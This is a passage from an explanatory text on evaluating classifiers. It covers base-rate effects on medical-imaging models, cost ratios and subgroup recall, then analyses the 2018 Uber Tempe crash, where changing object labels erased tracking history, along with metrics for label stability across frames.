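Disease rates also differ between a specialist clinic, where other doctors have already selected the patients, and a screening programme for the general public. In the eye test set, 22% of the pictures were critical. The model correctly labelled 1,122 of the 1,777 critical pictures and mislabelled at most 227 of the 6,171 safe ones as critical, so about 83% of its "critical" labels were right. If only 5% of pictures were critical and the model made errors at the same rates within each group, about 47% of its "critical" labels would be right,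 and about 2% of its "safe" labels would be wrong instead of 10%.

Calibrated probabilities need a similar correction. Suppose a model is calibrated for a clinic where 5% of lesions are melanomas, and it gives a lesion a melanoma probability of 0.15. In a screening programme where 0.5% are melanomas, the lesion's odds of being a melanoma should fall by the same factor as the overall odds, which reduces the probability to about 0.017. A rule with a threshold of 0.10 would refer this patient before the correction but not after. The calculation assumes that melanomas and harmless lesions look the same in both places. It fails if the screening programme finds melanomas at an earlier stage or uses a different camera.

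### Who decides what a mistake costs

The referral threshold of 0.10 in the previous section assumed that missing a melanoma is nine times as bad as making a needless referral. At that ratio, it was better to refer all 100 lesions in the group with 15 melanomas. If a miss is only four times as bad, referring none of them is as bad as making 60 needless referrals, while referring all of them makes 85. Referring none is then the better choice, although it misses all 15 melanomas. The probabilities are the same in both cases, and the decision changes only because of the ratio, which someone has to choose.

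Patients, clinics and insurers have different reasons for choosing how heavily to weight a missed cancer relative to a needless biopsy or referral. A patient may accept many needless biopsies to avoid one missed cancer. A clinic with a long waiting list has to consider that each needless referral delays someone else, and an insurer may look mainly at the bill. Ferrer's advice to set error costs together with experts in the task helps with the medical consequences, but doctors cannot decide on their own how much those consequences matter to patients. A developer should at least publish the cost ratio and show how the results change across a reasonable range of ratios.

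A metric's definition also determines which errors count as harmful. Toure and Stephens exclude confusion between grades 2 and 3 from their critical miss rate, reasoning that the patient still receives treatment. But their grade 3 combines two grades that both require urgent referral. The model labelled 220 of the 455 grade 3 pictures as grade 2, and a patient misgraded this way might wait too long. Counting these pictures as critical misses would raise the total from 655 to 875, or 49% of all critical pictures.

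### Patients hidden by the average

A model can perform well on average and still work badly for one group of patients. A model that finds 900 of 1,000 melanomas has an overall recall of 90%, but it might find 874 of 950 on light skin (92%) and only 26 of 50 on dark skin (52%). With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall on dark skin would run from about 37% to 66%, which is wide but still far below 92%. With five cases, a tester could conclude very little.

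Average accuracy can also stay about the same while the affected patients change. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small network with a larger one for chest X-rays, mean accuracy went from 83.0% to 82.8%. But in about 5% of cases, the 50 copies went from all agreeing to partly disagreeing, or the reverse. Before such an update, a hospital should check which patients receive different answers and whether they come mostly from one group.

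## The 2018 Tempe crash and changing classifications of one object

The retinal models graded each picture once, but a self-driving car classifies the same object many times a second and uses the label to predict where the object will go, so it matters whether the labels agree. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing her label and never classified her as a pedestrian.

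### The labels in the last 5.6 seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence from the car's records. The table is based on its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Uber's system could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
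|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
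| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, there was no longer room to do so, and the system detected an emergency for the first time.

The system predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, which was the list of places where the system had already detected it. The goal depended on the label. For example, the system normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the system did not count it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions. It then had no record of the pedestrian's movement, so it usually predicted that she would stay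 where she was.

Each change of label therefore discarded the evidence that Herzberg was moving towards the car's lane. The label had to be correct as well as stable for the system to predict her crossing. When the system labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. It did not assume that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, but it could predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

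Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This version differed from the one in the crash in several ways, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the history would have helped on its own.

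### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the misclassification, as the probable cause. The operator, who sat in the driver's seat, failed to monitor the road and the system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds to one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

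The National Transportation Safety Board found that three failures at Uber contributed to the crash: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The board also found that the crash was partly due to the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and to the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

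The classifier was only part of the problem. A separate finding was that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered people crossing mid-block. Either a better classifier or an attentive operator might have prevented the crash.

### Measuring the spread of answers about one object

Frame-by-frame accuracy gives such a sequence almost no weight. At ten frames a second, 5.6 seconds is 56 frames, and getting all of them wrong in a test of a million frames lowers accuracy by less than 0.006 percentage points. As in the first section's ten-frame example, accuracy also cannot distinguish repeated errors on one pedestrian from single errors on many.

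The normalised Gini measure shows how much the answers about one object vary. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to a model's answers to one question as the picture became more corrupted, but it works equally well for the frames of a tracked object:

G = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ πₖ²)

Here K is the number of possible labels and πₖ is the share of the answers that gave label k. The part in brackets is the probability that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, differ. The factor in front rescales it so that G is 1 when all labels have equal shares. Unlike prediction dispersion over a test set, G describes a single object.

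Suppose a classifier chooses among four labels and gives five frames of a pedestrian the labels vehicle, vehicle, other, other and bicycle. The shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, their squares add up to 0.36, and G is 4/3 × 0.64 ≈ 0.85. If all five frames get the label "vehicle", G is 0, the same as if all five labels were correct.

G also ignores the order of the answers, which mattered a great deal in Uber's design. An earlier measure, the flip probability, does depend on order. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which an ImageNet picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of adjacent frame pairs in which the top answer changes. The flip rate divides this by the flip probability of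 AlexNet, an older network, because some kinds of change are harder than others.

| Labels for five frames of a pedestrian | Accuracy | G | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in all five | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle in all five | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle, vehicle, other, other, bicycle | 0% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Vehicle, other, vehicle, other, bicycle | 0% | 0.85 | 1 |
| Pedestrian four times, then vehicle | 80% | 0.43 | 0.25 |
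| Pedestrian, pedestrian, vehicle, pedestrian, pedestrian | 80% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The last two rows have the same accuracy and the same G, but a system that drops an object's history whenever its classification changes would restart the history once for the first row and twice for the second.

For Herzberg, weighting each label by how long it lasted gives a G between 0.82 and 0.88, depending on how the period of switching was divided between "vehicle" and "other". A tester who saw this value would have known that something was wrong. But if the system had misclassified her as a vehicle the whole time, G would have been 0, the best possible score.

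### What the stability measures found

Small changes to a picture could change older networks' predictions. When the size of an ImageNet picture changed gradually, ResNet-18's prediction changed between 15.6% of adjacent frames. Averaged over ten kinds of change, ResNet-50 changed its prediction 58.0% as often as AlexNet, and ResNeXt-101, a larger network, did so 43.2% as often.

Sui and colleagues used G to choose test questions, not to rank models. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures and applied 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They kept 849 questions on which three small models had changed their answers, favouring those with a high G and varied content. They point out that a question a model gets wrong at every strength has a G of 0, so a low G doesn't mean the question is easy.

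They tested 13 vision-language models on these questions. Corruption made models wrong in 23% of the cases where they had been right about the clean picture, and they stayed wrong in 90% of the cases where they had been wrong. Emu3-Chat had the lowest accuracy on clean pictures (35.2%), but it kept the same answer under corruption 79.6% of the time, more often than the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL (66.7% accuracy), which did so 75.3% of the time. These rates probably exaggerate the usual effect of corruption, because the researchers selected questions that are sensitive to it.

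Even an unchanged answer can become less reliable. Sui and colleagues also calculated a robustness alignment score, which falls when a model's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether its answer is right. Qwen2.5-VL still had the highest accuracy on the corrupted pictures, 55.2%, but the worst alignment score. The models' confidence in answers that remained correct fell slightly on average.

### Keeping labels stable in video

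One remedy is to combine predictions from several frames. For traffic signs, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) takes the most common label over the last five frames of each tracked sign and locks it once the predictions are confident and consistent enough. A later "unknown" cannot replace a locked label, and another class can replace it only with enough contrary evidence. In Tempe, such a rule might have stopped the switches between "vehicle" and "other", but it could also have locked in "vehicle" and the wrong predicted path that came with it.

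*Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) describes the same danger in classifying animals. Its method accumulates a classifier's probabilities over the frames of each animal, which can reinforce a systematic bias, particularly against rare species. It reports accuracy and F1 for individual frames but acknowledges that neither directly measures how often an animal's label changes between frames. It proposes also reporting the flip rate and the accuracy for each tracked object, which together would reveal labels that are unstable and labels that are consistently wrong.

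Counting flips requires matching the same object across frames, and matching errors can look like label changes. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured this effect in drone video, using a model that labels every pixel. Across five scenes, an average of 30.25% of pixels changed label between consecutive sampled frames. After the researchers corrected for the drone's movement, 26.24% still did.

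Testers can also turn stability into a pass-or-fail rule. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites Tempe as a reason to look beyond single frames. One example rule in the paper requires a system to classify a new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. The paper's formal language lets a program check recorded data for violations, in some cases without true labels. Uber's system would have failed, because it had to settle on a label by 4.6 seconds before the impact and was still changing it at 1.2 seconds. But a system that labelled Herzberg a vehicle throughout would have passed, so testers also need to check that the class is right.

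### From a label to an action

How much harm a wrong label does depends on how the car uses it. In the first section, labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist counted as a minor error because both are people. The error does no harm if the car brakes for both. But Uber's system predicted that a bicycle would continue along its lane, so labelling Herzberg as a bicycle led it to predict that she would stay out of the car's way.

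The same error can also have different effects a second apart. The label "bicycle" gave the car no reason to brake 2.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds it came with a correct collision warning. Both errors fall in the same cell of the confusion matrix, and an ordinary cost matrix would weight them equally. The harm from a medical error likewise depends on the treatment that follows, but in driving, the position and speed of everything nearby can change the harm within a fraction of a second.

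Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, calculate how a classifier's confusion matrix affects a whole system. Their example is a car approaching a pavement that is empty or has a pedestrian or another object on it. The car must stop at a given point if there is a pedestrian and must not stop otherwise. For each true class, they add up the probabilities of all the labels that would lead the car to take a given action. Repeating this for every step of the journey gives the probability that the car obeys its rules. Because some rules forbid needless stops, maximising recall for pedestrians is not always best.

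The calculation draws a new label from the confusion matrix at every step, so it treats errors in different frames as independent. An invented example shows how much this assumption matters. In any one frame, a classifier labels 90% of pedestrians and 2% of harmless objects "pedestrian", and the car has five frames to decide whether to brake. In the last column, the errors persist, so the same 10% of pedestrians get a wrong label in every frame.

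| The car brakes if "pedestrian" appears in | Pedestrians it brakes for, independent errors | Harmless objects it brakes for, independent errors | Pedestrians it brakes for, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one frame | 99.999% | 9.6% | 90% |
| At least three frames | 99.1% | 0.008% | 90% |
| All five frames | 59% | Almost none | 90% |

If errors are independent, one design misses one pedestrian in 100,000 and another misses 41%, even though both have the same confusion matrix. No voting rule helps when errors persist on the same object. Testers therefore need to know how errors cluster on individual objects.

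Uber's system also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the system suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms and let the operator take over. If the collision was still unavoidable after that, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the severity of an impact.

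Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within the system's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph without any change in the labels. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast. With the same labels and maximum braking force, this would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

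The Volvo's own emergency braking could also detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

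### Safety standards at the time of the investigation

In November 2019, when the NTSB adopted its report, US federal safety standards set no requirements for automated driving systems or automatic emergency braking. The federal road safety agency had not proposed any minimum performance test for automated driving systems. Its guidance covered 12 areas of safety, including how a vehicle detects and responds to objects and how developers validate their systems. Developers could submit a voluntary safety self-assessment, which did not need the agency's approval. The guidance gave no way to judge whether a developer's safety processes were good enough.

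Two other organisations had tested what cars do rather than how they label objects. Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme, found that a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of safety technology as the crash car could travel at up to 37 mph and still avoid an adult crossing the road. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the Tempe crash with a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard 2017 XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Such tests measure the outcome directly, regardless of the label, but they cover only the situations the testers stage.
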